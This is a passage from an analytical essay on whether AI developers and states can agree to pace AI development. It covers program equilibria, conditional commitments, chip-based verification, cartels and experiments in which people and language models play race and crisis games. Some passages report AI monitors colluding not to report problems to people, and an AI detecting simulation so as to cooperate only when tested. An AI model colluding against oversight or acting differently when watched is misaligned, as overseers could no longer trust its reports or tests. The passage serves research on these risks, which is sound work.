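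*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes another approach that is easier to build. The program cooperates with a small probability, say 10%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. The 10% chance stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. The chain ends after about ten steps on average, and both cooperate. An opponent that always raced would get 5 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, or 1.4 on average, which is much less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. With three players, each program has to simulate two others, so each simulation starts 1.8 more on average and the number of simulations keeps growing. Simulation would also fail against an AI system that could tell when it was in a simulation, because it could cooperate there and defect in the real exchange.

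All of these programs have complete information about their opponent. Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that get only partial information. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency allowed equilibria to sustain more cooperation, and more cooperation also emerged when successful programs spread through a population. With the payoffs above, a program that never misclassified an honest opponent would have to detect a cheating one at least half the time to sustain cooperation.

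The experiments, however, were about a danger to safety methods that rely on AI systems to check each other and report problems to people. If the systems know enough about each other to trust a deal, they may agree not to report anything. Duclaux and colleagues therefore suggest controlling how much AI agents can know about each other. But developers who wanted their AI systems to uphold a pacing agreement would want those systems to know a lot about each other.

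### Conditional promises and what makes them binding

A promise by one side alone achieves nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, so Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2010 that each player's commitment should depend on the others' commitments. According to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), Kalai and colleagues also let players play without committing to anything in advance. This fits AI developers, since nobody can force all of them to commit.

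Businesses already use such commitments. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a paper by Kalai and co-authors, gives the example of sellers who promise to match any competitor's price. A seller that cuts its price then wins no customers, so all of them can keep charging the monopoly price. A contract is similar, because each party's duty to honour it depends on the other's. Hassabis's statement that he would support a pause if every competitor paused too was similarly conditional, but it did not commit Google to anything.

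DiGiovanni and Clifton extended the approach to private information, with programs that disclose a secret only if the other side's program will not exploit it. In the earlier example, where A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is weak, A could commit to offering 0.25 to a B that proves it is weak and 0.55 to a B that proves it is strong. Each type of B gets 0.05 more than before, and A's average rises from 0.6 to 0.63. All of these gains come from avoiding the war between A and a strong B.

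These schemes have two requirements that the mathematical results assume are met. First, players must be able to prove that the program they disclose is the one they run. Tennenholtz assumes a shared computer that runs every player's program, so no player can show one program and run another. Second, whoever acts on the program's output must be bound to follow it. Tennenholtz notes that the computer works out each player's action but need not have the authority to perform it, so a company whose program chose "pace" could still tell its engineers to race.

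Disclosure is difficult too. A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers, and reading them does not reliably show what it will do. Handing them over would also give a rival the technology that the two sides are competing over. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* objects more generally that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. A small program with one job, such as deciding whether a data centre may start a training run, would be much easier to disclose and check.

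The program could also be a legal text. Duclaux and colleagues say company bylaws and constitutions can serve this purpose. A government could pass a law that limits training as long as a rival country verifiably does the same. Domestic courts could enforce the law against companies, but the legislature could still repeal it.

### Chips that report and chips that refuse

Special hardware might supply some of the missing proof. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), from a report series commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, studies a proposed device that sits beside an AI chip and can produce verifiable claims about what the chip has done or will do. The report compares two kinds of agreement. Under a verification agreement, the chips would only report, and governments would respond to any breach. Under a ruleset agreement, the chips would block forbidden work, such as training a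 model above a certain size before it had passed safety checks. Changing the rules would require digital signatures from all or most of the participating states.

Their model of stability has two states. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, losing a race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0, and winning safely is worth v. A race ends in catastrophe with probability d, and otherwise the state that defected first wins with probability w. Neither state wants to defect if

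v(1 − d)w < 1.

If v is 1.5 and d is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 74%. If v is 2, the limit falls to 56%. Fast detection should keep that chance close to 50%, because the other side can start racing almost at once.

The assumption that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe makes agreements look safer than they are, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. If losing were worth 0.5, the limit in the first case would fall from 74% to 61%. A state that was already far ahead might also refuse to sign. With v at 1.5, a risk of catastrophe (d) of 10% and an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 1.08 to the leader, so its rival would have to offer concessions worth more than 0.08. If the leader put the risk at 20%, racing would be worth only 0.96, and it would sign without concessions.

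Verification alone would not be enough if a state could win decisively by breaking the rules for a short time. If chips reported almost in real time, the state might have only a few hours to do this. Aarne and Petrie don't find a victory that fast plausible at present. They also warn that a verification agreement could collapse suddenly. Each side would still have huge numbers of unrestricted chips, which it could switch to forbidden work as soon as the agreement broke down.

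Aarne and Petrie judge that verification agreements would probably be more stable overall than rulesets. Their reason is that if one state secretly found a way around a ruleset, its rivals' chips would still be restricted, so that state might build a longer lead than it could under a verification agreement. It could also refuse to sign updates that its rivals needed. The advantage of rulesets is that a government could not abandon one just by changing its mind. It could leave gradually by making ordinary chips, but the others would have time to react.

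Both kinds depend on hardware that rival governments trust. Each bloc could build its own security processor, and every device could contain both processors and lock if their outputs differed. Inspectors could also take apart randomly chosen chips. If they tested one chip in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 tampered chips, but only about a 10% chance if 100 had been tampered with. Random tests are therefore better at detecting a secret programme that needs many chips than at preventing the theft of a finished model, which might require tampering with only one.

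Hardware can show what a computer did, but not what a leader intends. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests using AI to detect whether leaders who sign treaties are lying, or building a superintelligence that would refuse to help its own country overpower others. A leader who passes the lie test could still change his mind or lose an election. A refusal built into the AI would last longer, but other countries would need proof that its owner had no second version without the refusal.

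### Asking an AI before giving up power

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* that human control would need less protection from treaties if the people in charge never chose to give it up. He expects people to ask their AI systems what would happen under different ways of running a company or a state, and to reject any that would leave humans powerless. Davidson also relied on truthful AI advisers, but he expected leaders to use their advice to coordinate. Greenblatt thinks ordinary self-interest is enough, because shareholders, board members and politicians want to keep their power and can vote accordingly.

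Competition might keep leaders from following good advice. One critic in the discussion imagined two teams. The first tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible, and the second adds the condition that its humans must stay in charge. The critic expected the first team to outlast the second if survival depends on power. Greenblatt answered that the second team's AI could compete just as hard while leaving the humans to decide how to use the proceeds. He argued that keeping people alive would be cheap, since feeding everyone takes about 1% of world output.

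Greenblatt accepted that making AI trustworthy could slow a developer down. In his example, two companies are equally likely to be ahead, by up to three months. The careful one stops for a month to work on alignment, which gives it an even chance of keeping control of its AI. The pause cuts its chance of finishing first from one in two to one in three, so its chance of both finishing first and keeping control is one in six. Greenblatt counts this as a failure of alignment rather than gradual disempowerment. It is also a coordination problem, because the careful company's chance would rise to one in four if both companies stopped for that month.

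Advisers may also serve their makers rather than their users. Another participant imagined an AI that confirms its user is losing power but won't help him reform the government, because the government controls what it may say. An adviser from a frontier developer might reflect that developer's belief that its own models are the safest. In the one-shot game models, a company with this belief raced no matter what its rival did. Advisers that gave rival companies the same estimate of the danger would help much more, but the companies would have to trust the same source.

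AI advice may help one side more than the other. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a post by one of the disempowerment paper's co-authors, considers what would happen if everyone had a loyal AI representative. Companies and states would have them too, and could pay for more computing power. A person who sues a large company today may outwit its better lawyers, who are still human, but he would have much less chance if his cheap AI model faced a far more capable one. A company's AI systems could also coordinate more easily than those of millions of people who want different things. The author therefore wants states that actively protect their citizens' influence, as well as personal representatives. One commenter proposed a government-run parliament in which every citizen had an equally powerful AI.

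It is uncertain how much an advantage in intelligence helps in a negotiation. The post's author says his research group tried to study bargaining between AI systems but had to scale the work down to almost nothing for lack of funding. A government that expected a rival's AI to outwit its own would have good reason to keep AI out of the negotiations.

### New ways for bargaining to fail

Even loyal and intelligent AI negotiators could fail to agree. Torges compares them to Kennedy and Khrushchev, who both saw nuclear war as a catastrophe but still came close to it during the Cuban Missile Crisis. He doubts that superhuman intelligence would have removed the danger, because several reasonable deals may exist and there is no logical rule for choosing between them.

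Suppose two AI systems negotiate over a joint gain of 100. One insists on shares that match each side's contribution, which would give its owner 70, and the other insists on equal shares. They demand 120 in total, so neither gets anything. A system may stick to its rule even when this leaves its owner worse off, because rivals could exploit a negotiator that accepted any offer. It might have learned the rule from human examples or in training, without anyone choosing it. Two systems may also start from different beliefs, so one considers its threat credible while the other thinks it is a bluff.

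Torges finds some support for this in experiments with people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other player refuses, neither gets anything. Average offers by Western university students usually fell between 42% and 48% of the sum, while averages across fifteen small societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Players from different cultures also tended to cooperate less with each other than players from the same culture, though the studies did not rule out distrust of strangers as the cause. This evidence is at most suggestive for AI systems, which don't differ from one another in the same ways people do.

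The systems could try to agree on a rule of fairness first, but each rule favours one side, so they would face the same problem again. Torges suggests that developers train their systems together or test them against each other before release. He also considers a single jointly built system, which would avoid bargaining between AI systems but require a much harder agreement between the developers. If one developer is clearly ahead, the others can adapt to its system. In a close race, each may set its system's behaviour before seeing what the others have done. Close rivals are therefore the most likely to build negotiators that clash, even though they are the best placed to pace themselves in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

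Fast, irrevocable commitments would make such clashes more likely. Suppose two sides would normally split 100 equally, but either can first bind itself to accept no less than 70. If only one commits, the other gets 30, and if both commit, they get nothing. Each side does better by committing if the chance that the other will commit is below 40%. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each commits 40% of the time, so 16% of negotiations fail. Each side gets 42 on average, compared with 50 if neither could commit. The conditional programs described earlier avoid this only if each side can read the other's program before its own commitment takes effect.

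Automatic enforcement carries a similar risk of acting too hastily. An AI monitor that checks every hour will detect a breach sooner than inspectors who visit once a year, but it has more chances to be wrong. If each check has a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, daily checks have about a 31% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and hourly checks are almost certain to produce one. If the response is automatic as well, two monitoring systems could escalate a mistake before anyone has looked at the evidence. A few days of human review would prevent many such mistakes. The delay would hardly weaken deterrence in most of the earlier repeated games, but it would be dangerous if a breach lasting hours could be decisive.

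AI may also change the balance of power faster than governments can negotiate, which would worsen the commitment problem Powell described. The post on AI and war puts the chance above 50% that a country which builds superintelligence alone will gain a decisive lead. Its rivals might attack before then, even if they would gladly accept a share of the benefits. Aarne and Petrie consider a guarantee that the leader will leave other countries' sovereignty and nuclear deterrents intact. Such a guarantee can cover only the threats that negotiators foresee, and by the time new ones appear, the countries that accepted it may be too weak to renegotiate. Other countries may therefore prefer to demand a lasting balance of power while they still have the military and economic strength to insist on it.

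## Experiments with people and with AI models

Economists have paid people to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas since the 1970s, and researchers have more recently given the same kind of game to language models. In these experiments, the researcher sets the payoffs, decides how likely another round is and sees every move, none of which an outsider can do with AI companies.

### How often people cooperate

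An experimenter can create a game with no known last round by announcing a fixed probability that each round will be followed by another. This probability serves as the discount factor. When Roth and Murnighan raised it from 0.105 to 0.895 in a 1978 study, first-round cooperation rose only from 19% to 36%. But their subjects played against a programmed opponent, had no chance to practise, and competed for a prize that went to the best player.

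Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 later papers with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. In these experiments people played several repeated games, one after another, and usually changed partners in between. From the pooled data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how many people would cooperate in the first round at Roth and Murnighan's payoffs:

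| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Games in the top row last 1.1 rounds on average and those in the bottom row last 9.5, yet beginners played them almost the same way. The difference grew as people learned that cooperation works in long games but not in short ones. This is a problem for anyone who relies on repetition to restrain AI developers, because the developers are playing this game for the first time and won't get fourteen practice games. Executives and diplomats have experience with other long relationships, but these experiments don't test whether it would help them here.

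People cooperated more often when patient players could sustain mutual cooperation as an equilibrium, but many still defected. In the first round of the seventh game, 14% of people cooperated when mutual cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and 49% did when it could.

One reason is that the condition leaves out the payoff from cooperating while the other player defects. Take the original payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose A thinks B will either play grim trigger or always defect. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium once the discount factor reaches 0.5, but at 0.5 A should cooperate only if it is certain that B will play grim trigger. A needs to be 50% confident of this when the discount factor is 0.6, 20% when it is 0.75, and 6% when it is 0.9. Economists call cooperation risk dominant when 50% confidence or less is enough.

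Dal Bó and Fréchette find that when cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk dominant, people cooperate about as rarely as in one-shot games. Even when it is risk dominant, they don't always cooperate much. Two experiments had the same 0.875 chance of another round and a similar temptation to defect, but differed in how much a player lost by cooperating alone. On a scale where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, a lone cooperator got about 0.3 in one experiment and −6 in the other. By the seventh game, 86% of people cooperated in the first experiment and about a third in the second, even though cooperating in the second was worthwhile for anyone at least 35% confident that the other player would cooperate.

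A developer that slows down alone and permanently loses its place at the frontier is closer to the second case. This supports Askell and colleagues' suggestion that protecting whoever cooperates alone can do more to encourage cooperation than raising its rewards.

People's experience in earlier games also affects whether they cooperate. Those whose last partner cooperated in the first round were 12 percentage points more likely to do so in the first round of the next game, although they were probably facing someone else. People were also more willing to cooperate after a long game than after a short one. A broken agreement in one area could therefore make people less willing to try another, even with new partners.

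Most subjects always defected, played grim trigger, or played tit for tat (cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move). Very few cooperated unconditionally. People therefore do punish defection, as the theory requires, but a large group never cooperates.

Evidence is mixed on whether people cooperate less when they know which round is last. In an experiment by Dal Bó, people cooperated more when the length was uncertain than when they knew the last round, though the average length was the same. Lugovskyy and colleagues found no such difference in contributions to a common fund, but contributions fell more sharply between the first and last rounds when people knew which round was last.

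### More firms and faster responses

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two Are Few and Four Are Many*, had people play the role of firms that could raise their profits by jointly limiting output. There was some collusion in markets with two firms, while output in markets with three was near the equilibrium of the one-round game. There was no collusion in markets with four or five firms, and some of these came close to full competition.

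That result is discouraging for an agreement among companies, since there are five American frontier developers, plus the Chinese ones. However, the subjects could not discuss output with each other, while executives and officials can negotiate over pacing. The result is more encouraging for an agreement between governments. If the United States and China could each control their own developers, there would be two players, the only number at which the experiment found collusion.

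Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, tested what happens when people can respond to each other almost immediately. Pairs played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds, could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, and earned money continuously. In most versions, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90%. Pairs cooperated less than half as much when the minute was divided into eight rounds, and almost never in one-shot games.

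Fast responses sustain cooperation because they leave a defector little time to profit. Suppose the earlier payoffs accrue continuously over the minute, and a partner takes one second to notice a defection and respond. The defector gains for one second and loses for the rest of the game. If the partner would otherwise have kept cooperating, defecting is profitable only when less than two seconds remain.

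The length of the delay matters only relative to the length of the game. If a race lasted five years and rivals detected a breach within a month, the delay would correspond to one second of a one-minute game. But in the experiment, the partner could switch back to defecting instantly and at full strength. A developer that has slowed down may need months to restart a large training run, and its rival's lead could keep growing in the meantime.

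### A catastrophe with an unknown threshold

In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied groups that had to prevent a disaster. Each player could contribute money to a common effort, and everyone suffered a large loss if total contributions fell short of a threshold. Groups that knew the threshold usually reached it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when players knew only the range in which the threshold lay.

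A simplified example shows why. Ten players each choose how many units to contribute, at a cost of 1 per unit, and each loses 30 if the total falls short of a threshold. Suppose they know the threshold is 100 and each plans to give 10. Anyone who gave nothing would save 10 but lose 30, so nobody wants to do that. Everyone giving nothing is also an equilibrium, because a player acting alone would have to spend 100 to avoid losing 30. This is a stag hunt, in which each player does best to cooperate if the others do, and an agreed target helps them coordinate on giving 10 each.

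If the threshold is instead equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 150, an extra unit within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The unit costs the contributor 1, but the lower risk is worth only 0.3 to the contributor and 3 to the whole group. Each player therefore wants the others to contribute but has no reason to contribute themselves, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. If research narrowed the range to less than 30 units, an extra unit within it would be worth more than 1 to the contributor, and the incentive to contribute would return.

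Frontier AI resembles the uncertain case. Developers don't know how capable a system can become, or how much safety work they can neglect, before it might cause a catastrophe. A developer can therefore always hope that one more training run is harmless, and it would bear only part of the damage if it were wrong.

Tests for dangerous capabilities could give companies an agreed stopping point, which might be easier to coordinate on than a vague duty to be careful. But agreeing on a test doesn't establish where the real danger begins. A developer that thinks the limit is too cautious would still be tempted to exceed it, so others would need a way to detect and punish violations. Better evidence about where the danger begins could reduce that temptation, and may do so more effectively than further proof of how terrible the disaster would be.

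### People in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people act as rival technology companies. In each round, each person chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. Each company earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe company earned 2.4 points and the Safe one 0.6.

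A race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it ended with probability 0.2 after each round, so the average length was nine rounds. The company that was further ahead at the end received 100 points, and tied companies got 50 each. A winner or tied company could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser always kept its points.

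In a nine-round race, players who never change their choice can expect these payoffs:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10%, two players do slightly better if both always play Unsafe, so there is no dilemma. At 60% and 90%, both gain a lot from mutual safety, and always playing Unsafe is a poor reply to a rival who is always Safe. Cheating just once is much more tempting. Even at 90%, a player who chooses Unsafe in one of nine rounds faces a setback risk of only 10% and wins by half a step. Against a rival who never responds, this is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying Safe. Mutual safety therefore depends on players responding to even one Unsafe move.

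Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research, and 340 completed the experiment. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. People did not play more safely at the highest risk than at the middle one, contrary to the researchers' prediction. A separate test of how willing people were to gamble did not predict their behaviour.

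The difference between 64% and 56% may reflect differences between the players rather than the level of risk. The researchers added the 10% version later, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version. Once they controlled for nationality and other personal characteristics, the differences between risk levels were no longer statistically significant.

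The rival's last move predicted behaviour better. In a model that also included both players' positions and the player's own last move, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. That difference would raise an even chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70%. The effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allowed some pairs to be more reckless overall than others. Two players can also become reckless together without either copying the other, so part of the association may not be imitation.

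The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is even weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often if both companies had chosen Safe in the previous round. This association was barely significant when the analysis included players' first choices, and not significant otherwise. After a player's own Unsafe move against a Safe rival, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, and they say the associations do not establish cause and effect.

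The setback in this game hits only the player who took the risk, so it resembles a liability rule more than a shared catastrophe. Raising the maximum penalty from 60% to 90% had no measurable effect, which is a weak reason to doubt Tan's proposal to restrain AI developers through liability. It is weak because the loser in the experiment escaped all liability, however many risks it had taken, whereas a real law could hold the loser liable too.

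### From paid volunteers to executives and governments

The prize in the race was worth £2 and a participant's total bonus was capped at £5, so the stakes were far smaller than losing a company or a war. Larger stakes might make people think harder about the danger, but they also make winning more attractive, so it is not obvious how they would change behaviour. Most experiments on repeated games use students, who don't have to answer to a board, voters or generals. The online participants in the AI race had an average age of 28 and also decided alone.

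The rules of the laboratory games also differ greatly from those AI developers and states face. Subjects couldn't buy a rival, lobby for a law or sign an enforceable contract. In the ordinary repeated games, they also couldn't use one defection to remove the other player from every later round. Contracts and laws could make real cooperation easier than in the laboratory, while a decisive lead could make it much harder. Subjects also knew their payoffs exactly and usually saw what the other player had done, and neither is true of AI developers.

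We can therefore infer little about what companies or states will do from the actual rates of cooperation. Comparisons between conditions are more useful. More firms, slower responses and a larger loss from cooperating alone all made cooperation harder in the experiments, and each has the same effect in theory for reasons that don't depend on who is playing. People also show no sign of working out the equilibrium and following it. In Fernández Domingos and Han's simplified theoretical model, players should switch to conditional safety at the highest risk, but their real players behaved much the same at 60% and 90% risk.

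### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same race to language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each of which played against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the average shares of Unsafe choices were:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano (OpenAI) | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 22% |
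| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano (OpenAI) | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | 83% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fell between the other two Google models. Models with similar averages can respond very differently to risk. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, which is how two identical players get the highest payoff in both cases. All three Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose. Gemini 3 Flash went from 100% Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10% to 54% at 90%. GPT-5-nano stayed between 12% and 15% at every risk level, and GPT-5.4-nano showed no clear trend.

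People's play varied much more than that of copies of the same model. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven typical patterns of play. Human players produced all eleven, while GPT-5-nano's games fell almost entirely into three. If many companies or ministries relied on the same model for strategic advice, they might all make the same choice at once. That would help if the model tended to cooperate with its copies, but a mistaken tendency would also spread to every user. These results don't show how a model would behave against a different one.

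The researchers also ran races with three to five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models. The payoffs changed with the number of players. If all the companies choose Safe, each earns 0.33 points a round with three companies but loses 0.2 with five. If all choose Unsafe, each earns 1.33 with three and 0.8 with five.

| Model | 3 companies | 4 companies | 5 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% Unsafe | 27% Unsafe | 22% Unsafe |
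| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% Unsafe | 87% Unsafe | 84% Unsafe |

The rate of Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of companies, even though safety became less profitable each round. This is weak evidence against the effect Huck and colleagues found in people, because there were only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it led or shared the lead (20%), but GPT-5.4-nano's choices hardly varied with its position.

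Pham and colleagues also varied a sentence in the instructions that described the executive a model was playing as more or less willing to take risks. The share of Unsafe choices was between 50 and 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious. For the two small OpenAI models, this sentence affected behaviour far more than the level of risk did. A company that wanted an aggressive AI adviser could apparently get one by adding such a sentence. Among people, measured willingness to gamble had almost no connection with their choices in the race, but this comparison is imperfect because the measure captures a person's existing attitude, while the sentence tells a model how to act.

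This matters for proposals to let AI systems negotiate or carry out agreements. If either of two governments could secretly change a model's instructions, both could inspect the model and still know little about how it would behave. Inspectors would have to verify the instructions as well as the model.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba that was not part of the comparison with people. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. When the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, its choices depended on which letter meant Safe. More capable models may do better, but their choices alone don't show that they understood the race.

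Other studies have found similar sensitivity to wording. According to Pham and colleagues, Robinson and Burden (2025) set one prisoner's dilemma in many stories, and the models' decisions varied substantially with the topic and the characters. Akata and colleagues (2025) found that models coordinated better and earned more in repeated games when asked to predict the other player's move before choosing their own. A model could evidently recognise a pattern in the other player's behaviour but not use it unless asked for a prediction.

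### Repeated dilemmas and simulated nuclear crises

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions. Successful strategies spread and unsuccessful ones died out. According to the summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which was disastrous for them among hostile players, while Anthropic's Claude adapted more flexibly. The models' written explanations referred to how long the game might last and what the opponent was likely to do, the two considerations that the theory of repeated games is based on.

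Payne's later experiment put three models in charge of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against a copy of itself. The scenarios ranged from disputes over resources to threats to a regime's survival. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match it. They could choose anything from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

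The share of games in which each model reached each level was:

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts or posturing | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The bottom row represents three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once. In GPT-5.2's two cases, a simulated accident turned an already extreme choice into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight concession options, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. Models sometimes became less aggressive, but only by reducing the level of violence.

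GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every time in games without an explicit deadline, but in games with one it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75%. Some opponents had learned to expect restraint and did not predict the change. This fits the theory that a known last round weakens cooperation, although each deadline belonged to a particular crisis scenario, whose stakes may explain part of the difference. A short pacing agreement with a fixed end date could create similar pressure, which the parties could reduce by negotiating a renewal well before the end.

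Payne also found that threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply, and that conflict accelerated when both sides found each other credible. Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterring a dash for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, which relies on the threatened side complying. Honest announcements built trust, but that trust could be misplaced. Claude's actions matched its stated intentions 84% of the time when little was at stake, but at higher levels of conflict it usually went further than it had announced. A government that judged a rival's AI by its conduct in minor disputes could badly misjudge how that AI would act in a major one.

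These results don't mean that AI advisers would make nuclear war likely. There were only 21 games, each ended with a winner, and the models played leading powers already in a crisis. That setting leaves much less room for a settlement that suits both sides than negotiations over pacing would. Claude Sonnet 4 is also older than Claude Sonnet 5, which mostly chose Safe in the AI race, so their different behavior could come from the model as well as from the game.

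Payne cites Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a scenario involving the United States and China. This is some evidence that people wouldn't all respond to a simulated crisis as aggressively as the models did. The models' choices also depended heavily on how the scenario was described. A government that wants to use such a system in a crisis would therefore need to test it under the deadlines and instructions it would face, and against the models its rivals use.

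## What cartels, industry self-regulation and arms control show

Rivals have agreed to restrain themselves many times outside the laboratory. Companies have fixed prices and policed one another's safety, and governments have limited the size of their fleets and missile arsenals. They had far more at stake than a £5 bonus, and some of their agreements lasted for decades.

### How long cartels last

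A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to raise prices, limit output or divide up customers. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that cartels would keep collapsing, because each member gains by secretly undercutting the rest. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, compared this prediction with many studies of cartels from the nineteenth century to the 1990s.

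Average durations in the larger samples range from 3.7 to 10 years, and most are near five. Zhou's *Evaluating Leniency* gives an average of eight years for a later sample that the same two economists collected. These averages are a poor guide to any single agreement. About half the cartels lasted less than five years, but 12% to 37%, depending on the sample, lasted ten or more. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before it first broke down.

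Researchers mainly know about cartels that prosecutors caught or that left good records. Some secret cartels may have lasted longer than any of these, and many failed attempts probably left no trace.

The number of members mattered less than theory and the laboratory experiments suggest. In one set of American cases, 52% of the conspiracies with ten or fewer firms lasted at least six years, compared with 64% of the larger ones. Other studies disagree on whether smaller cartels last longer. Levenstein and Suslow attribute the durability of large cartels mainly to the trade associations that nearly always ran them. High prices may also keep weak firms in business, so a successful cartel ends up with more members. Having only a few AI developers should still make an agreement easier to reach, but these cases suggest that good organisation can make up for larger numbers.

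### What breaks them up

Levenstein and Suslow looked closely at 50 cartels in 19 industries. New firms entering the market ended just over a third of these cartels, and disputes over terms ended about a quarter. War ended 15% and legal action a little over 10%. Cheating ended only three. Cheating seems more important in the larger samples, at 24% to 59% of breakdowns, but those figures also include other disagreements among members.

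High prices attract newcomers to a cartel's market, and a pacing agreement would similarly attract newcomers to AI development because a slow-moving frontier is easier to reach. American salt producers repeatedly tried to limit output in the nineteenth century, but each attempt collapsed within a year or two because others could too easily start making salt. The risk of collapse can also grow with time. In Andrew Dick's study of American export cartels, a cartel in its tenth year was 28% to 48% more likely to dissolve than one in its fifth. In another study, new technology ended four of 54 international cartels, including those for rubber and nitrate.

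The most successful cartels worked to keep outsiders out of their markets, and several got governments to help with tariffs or regulations. Requiring a licence for large training runs could similarly protect a pacing agreement from outsiders. It would also protect companies that already had licences from competition, which is a good reason to be suspicious when they ask for such a requirement.

The American company Dow Chemical had an agreement with German bromine producers that reserved certain regions for the Germans. When war stopped the Germans from exporting, they could no longer retaliate, and Dow began selling in their regions as soon as it realised this. Dow had kept the agreement only while the other side could hurt it, as players do in models of a decisive lead.

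### How members watched each other

In Green and Porter's theory, occasional price wars deter cartel members from cheating. Levenstein and Suslow find that in practice price wars are rarely a sign of a successful cartel. Long-lived cartels concentrated on monitoring their members, so they seldom needed price wars.

The strongest method was a joint sales agency, which sold every member's output so that no member could cut prices. Seven of the 19 industries used one. Several European cartels sent their figures to Fides, a Swiss company that returned only the totals, so members did not see each other's figures. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, executives exchanged sales figures every month. If a company exceeded its quota, it had to buy the following year from one that had fallen short.

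International cartels with a compensation scheme, which is similar to the earlier example of a punishment that compensates the victim, were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up, but retaliation may not have been the cause, since cartels already in trouble have more cheating to retaliate against.

There is also some evidence that cartels last longer when their members are patient. Levenstein and Suslow, in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, studied over 500 cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. More of them broke up when real interest rates were high, presumably because firms then cared less about future profits. In a sample of international cartels, market interest rates made no difference, but changes in the firms' own discount rates did.

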